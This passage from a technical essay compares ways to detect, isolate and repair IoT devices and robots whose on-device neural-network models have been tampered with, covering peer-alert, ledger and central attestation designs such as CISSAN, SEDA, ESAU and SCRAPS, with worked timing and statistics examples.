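HEALED also conflicts with model diversity. If every device has its own version of the network, as with VeilNN, no neighbour has the right weights to send. The owner then has to keep a clean copy of each version, either on a server or in protected storage on the device.

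Ibrahim and colleagues state that HEALED can repair a device but cannot prevent another attack on it, so an attacker who is still beside the robot can flip the bits again. Repair also cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. Oesch and colleagues note that revoking a device's credentials can cut it off from future updates and keys, but cannot recall weights that an attacker has already extracted.

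### When the damaged device won't cooperate

Altered software can block a repair. HEALED will find the device again at a later check, but the device stays damaged. In *ACFA*, Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes aim to guarantee healing.

A timer can also reset a device, whatever the device's main software does. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes devices that reset when a timer runs out unless they receive regular tickets from a hub. The hub stops issuing tickets if a device behaves suspiciously or someone discovers a new vulnerability. Neighbours could issue the tickets instead, but either way an attacker who jams the radio for long enough can force healthy devices to reset.

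Some machines need a faster response than others. The University of Pennsylvania's *Resilient Execution with Bounded-Time Recovery (REBOUND)* is based on the observation that inertia or stored heat keeps many physical systems from changing quickly, so they can tolerate a brief fault if correct control returns soon enough. Gandhi describes a simulated cruise control at 65 miles per hour in which the car misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds before REBOUND restored control. At that speed, a car travels about 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds.

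An alert that takes 2.4 to 7.4 seconds, as on the robots' ledger, is much too slow for this kind of recovery. The attacked machine needs its own immediate safeguard, while the alert gives other machines time to prepare. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a time limit to groups of robots, limiting how long a compromised member, which could also block or hit the others, can interact with the group.

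### CISSAN: excluding a device

If nobody can repair a device quickly, the others may have to work without it. CISSAN, a European research project, built a test network that does this automatically. The network represents public transport, electricity grids and tunnel construction. CELTIC-NEXT's *Collective intelligence supported by security aware nodes* lists a project budget of about €8.5 million and partners from universities and industry.

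In the electricity part, small industrial controllers monitor their own files, processes and network connections and send one another reports of anything unusual. CISSAN's *Collective intelligence algorithms for secure device communication and enhancing overall network security* (2026) explains how each recipient compares a report with its own observations. The agreement φ is the number of anomaly types that both controllers observed, divided by the number that at least one of them observed. If neither observed any, φ is 1. The recipient then updates its trust in the sender:

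new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × φ

Suppose a controller starts with a trust of 1 and its reports stop matching those of its peers completely. With a fixed weight of 0.2, its trust falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41, so a network with a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it after four reports. CISSAN describes trust as slow to gain and quicker to lose, but with a fixed weight this formula raises and lowers trust at the same rate.

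The rule has a more serious weakness in a localised attack. If an attacker changes one controller's model and its monitor detects the change, the controller reports an anomaly that no other controller has. Its trust falls and the network isolates it, as intended. But if the attacker also makes the monitor send empty reports, these match the healthy controllers' reports, and the damaged controller keeps its full trust. CISSAN acknowledges that two compromised devices could agree with each other and expects the rest of the group to expose them, but the group can't do this when every report is empty.

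### What the shared record adds

A central management server combines the controllers' trust scores. When a device's score falls below the threshold, the server has the device's network port moved to a quarantine network, and other machines take over its security tasks. The server also records the final score, the threshold, the anomalies that led to the decision and the length of the isolation in a shared ledger. More than half of the ledger's hub computers must approve the entry. Like the robots' ledger, this one stops when too few of them respond.

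CISSAN's *Blockchain-based security solutions for IoT networks* (2026) states that no single component can change a device's access on its own, but its technical description suggests that the management server can, because the service that isolates devices acts on that server's command. The hubs verify signatures, the order of the records and anomaly scores that the ledger computes separately from the server's trust scores. They therefore confirm what the server decided, but don't appear to assess independently whether the decision was justified. This makes the ledger useful for an audit or an appeal, though the management server still makes the decision.

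*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) presents a protocol that works without such a server. Robots accuse peers they see misbehaving, pass the accusations on, and each compute their own blocklist by matching accusers with accused robots. They can block every faulty robot only if each group of faulty robots has at least as many honest accusers as members. Blocking three damaged robots therefore requires at least three honest accusers, who could be hard to find when the attack has few visible effects.

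### What the CISSAN partners have tested

The University of Jyväskylä reports that the partners showed the system in live demonstrations at the final review on 22 April 2026. CISSAN (2026) describes a scenario with a simulated attack on one controller. The controller's trust falls below the threshold, the network isolates it, and the server produces a report that other organisations can read.

In another part of the demonstration, someone unplugs a Raspberry Pi. The system checks every 15 seconds whether each device responds and marks it offline after five missed checks, so detection takes 60 to 75 seconds. The system then moves the device's tasks to healthy machines.

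These tests show that the sequence works in a laboratory. The connection to real buses and trams only reads their position data, so the system cannot exclude a vehicle. For transport, CISSAN leaves the validation of false alarms and operating procedures to later work.

The tests also revealed two causes of wrongful exclusion. The network used one trust threshold for every kind of device, although tunnel sensors naturally vary more than grid controllers, and normal variation brought some devices closer to that threshold. The network could also mistake brief connection problems for a device failure and lower the device's trust score. CISSAN proposes setting a threshold for each type of device and measuring connection quality separately.

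### When the response does the damage

Wrongly excluding one tunnel sensor among many may be a nuisance, but Oesch and colleagues warn that wrongly excluding a drone or a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. They also point out that an attacker may trigger an alarm on purpose. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, and an attacker who sets off this protection may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment without changing any of the model's weights.

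Oesch and colleagues want owners to decide in advance what a device may keep doing while nobody can verify it. The device could give up the suspect function and keep the one people depend on most. For example, a heart monitor could continue to display the pulse and sound simple alarms, but suspend its neural network's diagnosis and call a nurse. A drone could stop using its camera model and land with simpler navigation.

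### Illustration: a graded policy for a factory robot

The following policy is an invented example for robot B, which sorts car parts in a hall with several similar robots. The robot normally runs one full model check per hour.

| Level | Trigger | What robot B does | When the level ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A signed alert from one robot in the same hall | Checks its model at once and then every ten seconds, reloads its weights and postpones model updates | After 30 minutes, if every check has passed |
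| Guarded | Alerts from two robots, or one failed check of its own that reloading fixes | Also works at half speed, ignores data from the suspects and asks a second robot to confirm each part | After two hours without a failed check, when robot B returns to Watch |
| Stopped | A check that still fails after reloading, or two failed checks within two hours | Moves its arm to a safe position and calls a technician | When the technician has found the cause and the model passes a new check |

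Suppose robot A reports a model mismatch at 10:00. Robot B checks its own model, finds no change and goes to Watch. At 10:12 robot C also reports a mismatch, so robot B slows down and stops using data from A and C. At 10:20 robot B's check fails. It reloads its weights, passes a new check and continues at half speed. When the check fails again at 10:26, robot B stops. Either someone is still attacking it or a memory cell is defective, and both require a technician.

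If robot A's alert was false, robot B spends 30 minutes making 180 checks. These take 1.8 seconds of processor time in total and do not reduce production. An attacker who controls only robot A cannot slow robot B down, but could send an alert every half hour to keep B from installing updates. Robot B therefore ignores further alerts from A until a technician has inspected A.

An attacker who controls both robots A and C can force robot B to work at half speed for two hours, losing an hour's production. The inspection rule prevents the attacker from repeating this, but robot B will miss any genuine alert from A or C in the meantime. The owner has to choose between these two risks.

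If Robot B loses its network connection while in the Guarded state, no second robot can confirm its results, so it puts the parts aside for a person to check later. Stopping would be safer for the parts, but it would let an attacker halt the robot by cutting a cable.

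## Central monitoring, and when it does better or worse than peer alerts

In the factory example, robot B calls a technician when it stops, because the next decision requires information that no robot has. Central monitoring leaves such decisions to one operator or server, which needs results from the whole fleet. Contacting thousands of devices one by one would be slow, so the strongest central designs let the devices do most of the collecting. SEDA (2015) passes results up a tree of devices. ESAU (2026) also uses a tree, and a cloud service evaluates the results.

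### SEDA: one total for a million devices

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA*, describe the first attestation protocol for large groups of devices. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator gives every device a signing key and a certificate for the digest of its approved software. When two devices become neighbours, they exchange certificates, store each other's approved digest and agree on a secret key.
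2. To start a check, the verifier sends a random number to any one device, which becomes the root of the tree. The root passes the request to its neighbours, and they pass it to theirs. Each device treats the first sender as its parent and refuses later requests from others, so no device counts twice.
3. Each device hashes its own software and sends its parent an authentication code for the digest. The parent checks the code against the approved digest it has stored.
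4. Each device also reports two totals for the branch below it: β, the number of devices that passed, and τ, the number that took part. If *b* is 1 for a child that passed and 0 for one that failed, the parent adds *b* + β for each child to its own β, and 1 + τ to its own τ.
5. The root signs the final totals together with its own digest and sends them to the verifier. In a fleet of *s* devices, the verifier accepts the result only if β = τ = *s* − 1 and the root's own digest is correct.

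In a fleet of eight, the verifier expects β and τ both to be 7. If a device at the end of a branch has altered software, β is 6 and τ is 7. If that device doesn't respond, both are 6. SEDA treats either result as a failure. To find out which device failed, the operator can use an extension in which parents add the identities of failed children to their reports. Asokan and colleagues recommend this for small fleets or when few devices are compromised, and a localised attack is such a case.

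The simulations covered fleets of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, with a delay of 20 milliseconds per link. In a tree, the running time grows with the number of levels, and a million devices with two branches each need only 20 levels. For a fleet of that size, the paper's formula, including link delays and a radio speed of 250 kilobits per second, gives about 1.3 seconds on the faster of two chip designs. On the slower one it gives about 67 seconds, including 57 seconds for a single signature at the root.

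A long row of devices is the worst arrangement for SEDA, but using the tree still saves time. For 1,000 devices in a row, the same calculation gives a little under a minute on the faster chip. If the verifier contacted the devices one after another, the link delays alone would add up to more than five hours.

The verifier doesn't have to be the operator or know what software each device runs, so a maintenance company could check a factory's robots while the factory keeps their set-up secret. But SEDA assumes that nobody physically tampers with a device, and that the network stays connected and its topology doesn't change during the check.

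Asokan and colleagues suggest having both the parent and the grandparent check each device, to stop a captured device from forging the results of the branch below it. An attacker would then have to capture two neighbouring devices, which may not be hard for someone already in the hall where both are installed. *SANA* describes a later protocol, also simulated with a million devices, in which the devices that combine the results don't have to be trustworthy.

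Asokan and colleagues also outline a use of the tree that comes close to a peer alert. The devices would start a check themselves at regular intervals and use the current time to calculate which of them serves as the root. The root would compare the reports with a list of all members and tell the rest of the fleet which devices are missing.

### ESAU: a cloud service that checks but has no access

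Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, designed a system for owners who want a cloud company to check their devices but not control them. Every device contains a TPM, a standard security chip that costs 20 to 80 US cents in bulk. The TPM maintains running digests of the software that the device loads. It also stores a secret supplied by the owner, which it releases only while those digests match their approved values.

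For each check, the owner logs in to the cloud service, selects the devices and supplies fresh random numbers. The service arranges the selected devices in a tree and encrypts a separate request for each one. A device reads its digest from the TPM, obtains the secret and combines it with the owner's random number to make a new session key. It then computes an authentication code for the digest. Parent devices combine their children's codes with XOR and pass the result up the tree with the digests. The service checks the combined code, compares each digest with the approved one and marks each device as good or bad.

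The service never has the secret, so it can't calculate the session keys and impersonate the owner to the devices. An altered device can't calculate a new key either, because its TPM no longer releases the secret. As in SCAP, the device loses access without anyone sending an order.

Hsu and colleagues measured the steps on a Raspberry Pi 4 and used the results to simulate 100,000 devices. A check took 3.2 seconds when each device had two branches, 2.1 seconds with four and 1.7 seconds with eight. A single device took about half a second, nearly all of it waiting for the TPM to release the secret. This delay made ESAU slower than SEDA in the same simulation. Hsu and colleagues also report 5.3 seconds for a single path of five levels, which is hard to reconcile with 3.2 seconds for the 17-level tree with two branches per device.

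ESAU runs the full check only every 30 to 60 minutes. In between, each device reads its own digests every two to five seconds and has to report any change to the verifier. A central server could therefore receive a warning within seconds. But the digests in a TPM change only when software adds a new measurement. If a fault flips a bit in neural network weights already loaded on the device, the digests stay the same until the device measures the weights again. To detect the change, the device would have to rehash the weights before each reading.

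Hsu and colleagues assume that the "untrusted" cloud in the paper's title is curious about the owner's secrets but follows the protocol, and that no attacker has compromised it. They also assume that attackers of the devices use only software. Someone who captured a single device could send a random authentication code. Because XOR merges all the codes into one, the combined code would then be wrong, and the service would have difficulty finding out which report was invalid.

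### Three choices behind the word "central"

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 protocols and found that the word "verifier" had no fixed meaning. In some protocols the verifier judges every device, while in others it only collects results that the devices have already judged. Both designs are central. The paper's framework therefore separates the party that starts a check, the party that judges the measurement and the party that relies on the result.

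The overview has 41 rows because one protocol appears in two versions. The first count below shows which party the user of the result has to trust.

| Trusted party | Rows |
|---|---|
| A verifier | 29 |
| The checked devices themselves | 3 |
| Selected devices that each lead a group | 1 |
| No such party | 8 |

By this count, most of the protocols are central. But the verifier evaluates the measurements in only 13 of the 29 rows that have a verifier. Each device evaluates its own measurements in eleven rows, and its neighbours do so in three. The remaining two depend on which other protocol they build on. These figures follow the classification by Ahmadi and colleagues, which lists SEDA as self-evaluating, although in SEDA the parent compares the digest. Requests come from a trusted party in 25 of the 41 rows and from a possibly compromised device in nine. In the other seven, the devices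 themselves determine when to run the check.

Even a single protocol can be labelled differently. Kibret (2021), in *Decentralized Mechanisms to Attest, Recover and Update IoT Networks*, presents DADS as decentralised because it spreads verification among the devices. Ahmadi and colleagues list it among the protocols with a verifier, and name the neighbouring devices as judges. Both descriptions can be right, since Kibret's is about who does the work, while Ahmadi and colleagues' is about whom the user trusts.

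The next table asks the three questions about some of the designs in this field.

| Design | Who starts the check? | Who judges? | Who learns the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | The verifier | The parent device, then the verifier for the totals | The verifier |
| ESAU | The owner | The cloud service | The owner and the cloud service |
| PADS | Each device, at a secret time | The device itself | Every device |
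| HEALED | Another device, chosen at random | That other device | That device and the healer |
| Robots' ledger | Each robot | The robot itself | Every subscriber |

For peer alerts, the last column matters most. A fleet could keep SEDA's verifier and still warn its members if the verifier sent the result back down the tree. An owner could also run PADS and read the map from a central office. The choice of judge affects security more than the choice of who receives the result, because an attacker who controls the judge can make a damaged device look healthy.

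### SCRAPS: a central judge without a central server

*SCRAPS*, by Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues, combines the two approaches by replacing the verifier with a smart contract, so that one program checks every device but runs on many computers instead of one. Its example is a city in which residents set up air quality sensors and research institutes buy the readings. The buyers and the sensor owners don't trust one another, and many sensors sleep most of the time to save power.

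The manufacturer publishes the approved digests for each type of sensor on the ledger, and only the manufacturer can change them. When a sensor wakes up, it queries the contract for any requested check. If there is one, the sensor receives the identity of the latest block, hashes its memory and signs the digest together with that identity. The block identity replaces the random number used in other protocols, because nobody can predict it. The contract compares the digest with the manufacturer's list and records the result. A buyer can then look up the result even if the sensor has gone back to sleep.

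The sensor has to answer only once per block, however many buyers ask. The hashing and the messages to the contract take about 2.5 seconds in total on a 150 MHz controller and about 46 seconds on a 20 MHz one. Checking a result takes the contract 26 milliseconds. Petzi and colleagues found no bottleneck in simulations with up to 25,000 devices.

The contract doesn't notify other devices of a failed check, so they learn about it only when they ask. In the simulations, the contract kept a passing device's reliability score at 1 for 300 seconds, lowered it gradually to 0.8 over the next 300 seconds, and then let the result expire. If an attacker alters a device just after a successful check, buyers may keep using its data for up to ten minutes. These times are based on an assumed minimum time for compromising a device, but a fault injection can take much less.

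SCRAPS also keeps one central authority, the manufacturer. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can add the digest of a malicious model to the approved list, and every honest computer on the ledger will accept it.

### How three damaged cameras disappear in an average

Suppose an operator has 1,000 cameras and compares 100 answers from each of them every day with the counts from the ticket barriers. Healthy cameras are right 90% of the time. An attacker damages three cameras so badly that their accuracy falls by 50 points. The average for the fleet falls by

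3 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.15 points

Chance alone moves the daily average by about 0.1 points, and a rainy day might move it by more. An operator who sees only the average would have no reason to suspect an attack, even though the counts from three stations are now useless.

The operator can detect the attack immediately from the same 100,000 answers by looking at each camera separately. A healthy camera gets about 90 of its 100 answers right, give or take three, and a damaged one gets about 40 right, give or take five. If the operator flagged every camera with fewer than 65 right answers, it would find all three damaged ones with hardly any risk of a false alarm. Averaging over smaller groups also helps. If the three cameras are among 20 from the same delivery, the average for that delivery falls by 7.5 points.

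Attesting each device separately avoids the problem because nothing is averaged. In a fleet of 1,000 with three altered devices, SEDA's verifier should receive a β of 999 but receives 996. In the overview by Ahmadi and colleagues, 34 of the 41 rows describe schemes that can also list individual devices, and most of these schemes have a central verifier.

But the problem returns if the operator checks only a sample to save time. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in fleets of more than 100,000 devices, a random sample of about 9% shows the state of the fleet to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. That is useful for tracking a widespread infection. If only three devices are altered, though, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

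0.91³ ≈ 75%

The operator would need to check 63% of the fleet to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a 2026 review of 110 publications by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, describes a scheme with a similar limit. Devices record their state in a compact shared array, and the verifier uses it to estimate the proportion that are compromised, but a proportion of 0.3% is easy to mistake for zero.

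Peer systems can have the same weakness. The robot swarms that discard outliers before averaging would also lose a true report from one damaged member. The weakness comes from averaging, not from central control, so a central server that keeps the individual results avoids it.

### How many units the attacker reaches first

Suppose an attacker alters a new unit every *m* seconds. Let *w* be the time from the first alteration until the other units have received a warning and responded to it. In the meantime, the attacker reaches about

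*w* / *m*

further units. This assumes that the response stops the attack, which is plausible for many network attacks but not for a pulse through the casing.

The table applies the formula to a large fleet, using the slowest delay that OwnYourAI reports for the robots' ledger and the 70 seconds that a PADS map needed to reach most of about 8,000 moving devices. The two rows marked "assumed" are illustrations. The devices respond as soon as news of the attack reaches them, except where a person decides.

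| Arrangement | *w* | Further units at one per 10 minutes | Further units at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that sends orders automatically (assumed) | 5 s | 0 | 5 |
| Robots' ledger | 7.4 s | 0 | 7 |
| PADS map, attack just before a check | 70 s | 0 | 70 |
| PADS map, average with a check every 10 minutes | 370 s | 0 or 1 | 370 |
| SCRAPS, attack just after a check | 600 s | 1 | 600 |
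| Central check every 30 minutes, average | 900 s | 1 or 2 | 900 |
| Server that waits for a person (assumed) | 1,200 s | 2 | 1,200 |

An attacker who needs ten minutes per unit probably has to walk from one to the next. A warning that takes 70 seconds and passes through a server therefore protects the second unit about as well as one that arrives directly in 5. The interval between checks and the time a person needs to decide matter far more, so running checks more often would protect that unit better than speeding up delivery.

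An attack that takes one unit per second almost certainly comes over the network. The ledger and the automatic server still save most of a large fleet, but a fleet of 40 robots would be lost before the PADS map had spread. The difference between the ledger and the server is small, and it could easily be larger in the server's favour. The five seconds allow for a device that reads its own digests only every few seconds, as in ESAU. If a robot ran the ledger prototype's 3.2-millisecond check at every inference and sent the result straight to a server in the same building, the server's order could reach the other robots in well under a second. A direct message from the robot to its peers would be about as fast.

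In a simultaneous attack, every device is hit before the first message arrives, so *m* is zero and warnings don't help. Each device depends on its own check and its own clean copy of the model. A central server can still find out how far the attack has spread and organise the repair.

The formula also assumes that the attacker keeps a steady pace. If a program copies itself and the number of altered devices doubles every minute, a delay of 7.4 seconds makes the outbreak only about 9% larger. In the 20 minutes that the person needs, the outbreak could grow a million-fold if there were enough devices to infect. For such attacks, waiting for a person is the worst choice in the table, even if that person would make the best decision.

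### When the server is slow, unreachable or compromised

The people who check alarms are more likely to delay central monitoring than the server is, since the server rarely lacks computing power. ESAU's service needs about three encryption operations per device, at 0.002 milliseconds each on the laptop in the test, which comes to 0.6 seconds for 100,000 devices. In an earlier example, a fleet of a thousand devices produced 86 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes more than 14 hours, or two full-time jobs. A real alarm that arrives in the evening may wait until the next morning.

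Petzi et al. and Kibret both criticise a central verifier as a single point of failure. This weakness matters more when the attacker can cause the outage. If the server is down for an average of nine hours a year, an attack at a random time has about a one in a thousand chance of coming during an outage. But an attacker who first cuts the cable to the server can be sure that it is down. In a two-hour outage, an attacker who needs ten minutes per unit can alter 12 more units without any warning reaching those units.

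Peer alerts close this gap if they travel by radio, as in PADS, but the same cut could also stop the robots' ledger.

An owner can also reduce the danger without peer alerts by giving every device a time limit. If a device receives nothing from the server for 15 minutes, it starts checking its model more often and accepts no updates. The attacker then has 15 undisturbed minutes instead of two hours. The drawback is that every ordinary network failure also triggers these measures across the whole fleet, and anyone can cause such a failure by cutting a network cable.

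A compromised server is worse than an absent one because it can suppress alerts and report damaged devices as healthy, so nobody looks for the fault. If it also distributes software, the attacker can use it to install an altered model on every device at once. An attack that would have taken a week with a probe then takes a few minutes. A captured member of a peer network can usually do far less damage, unless all members share a key, as in PADS.

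Owners can limit the harm from a compromised monitoring server by dividing powers among several machines. In SEDA, the verifier receives the state of the fleet but cannot approve new software, because the devices accept only certificates signed by the operator. In ESAU, the cloud service checks the devices but cannot log in to them. If the owner also keeps the key for signing models on an offline computer, an attacker who takes over the monitoring server can hide an attack but cannot spread one. The devices could still alert one another to failed checks that the server hides.

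### What a centre can do that peers cannot

A central operator can combine alerts from places that have no contact with one another. Suppose 1,000 cameras hang in 50 stations, and worn memory cells damage one camera a month on average. One night, three cameras in three different stations report a mismatch. The neighbouring cameras in each station receive only one alert, which looks like an ordinary defect. The operator receives all three, can calculate that three independent defects in one night should happen about once in 440 years, and can look for a common cause.

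A shared ledger or a PADS map covering all the stations would let the cameras count the three failures too, but they would still lack the delivery records, repair logs and visitor lists that could explain the failures. A person with these records might notice that the same technician visited all three stations, or that the manufacturer had replaced the model that night without updating the reference digest. The cameras would send the same three reports in both cases, but in the first the operator should warn the stations on the technician's route, and in the second there is no attack.

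IBM's virus records from the early 1990s are also evidence for central reporting, since incidents became smaller after companies set up central teams. Those teams could send someone to every affected PC, so a monitoring server that only displays alerts would probably achieve much less.

A fleet also needs a central authority for lasting repairs. If an attack uses a flaw in the software that loads the model, vigilance only gains time until somebody writes and signs a corrected version. Neighbours can help distribute the new version. In SEDA, an updated device sends its neighbours the new certificate, and they replace the digest they had stored for that device. Kibret presents Airmed, which repairs devices with the help of their neighbours, much as HEALED does, and can distribute updates in the same way. In simulations with thousands of devices, Airmed restored 95% of them in ten minutes.

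During such a recovery, an attacker who takes ten minutes per unit would reach about one more unit. An attacker who takes one second per unit would reach 600, so the devices would need to block the attack before installing the correction. A neighbour's warning is enough for blocking, which is easy to reverse, but installing the correction should require the owner's signature.
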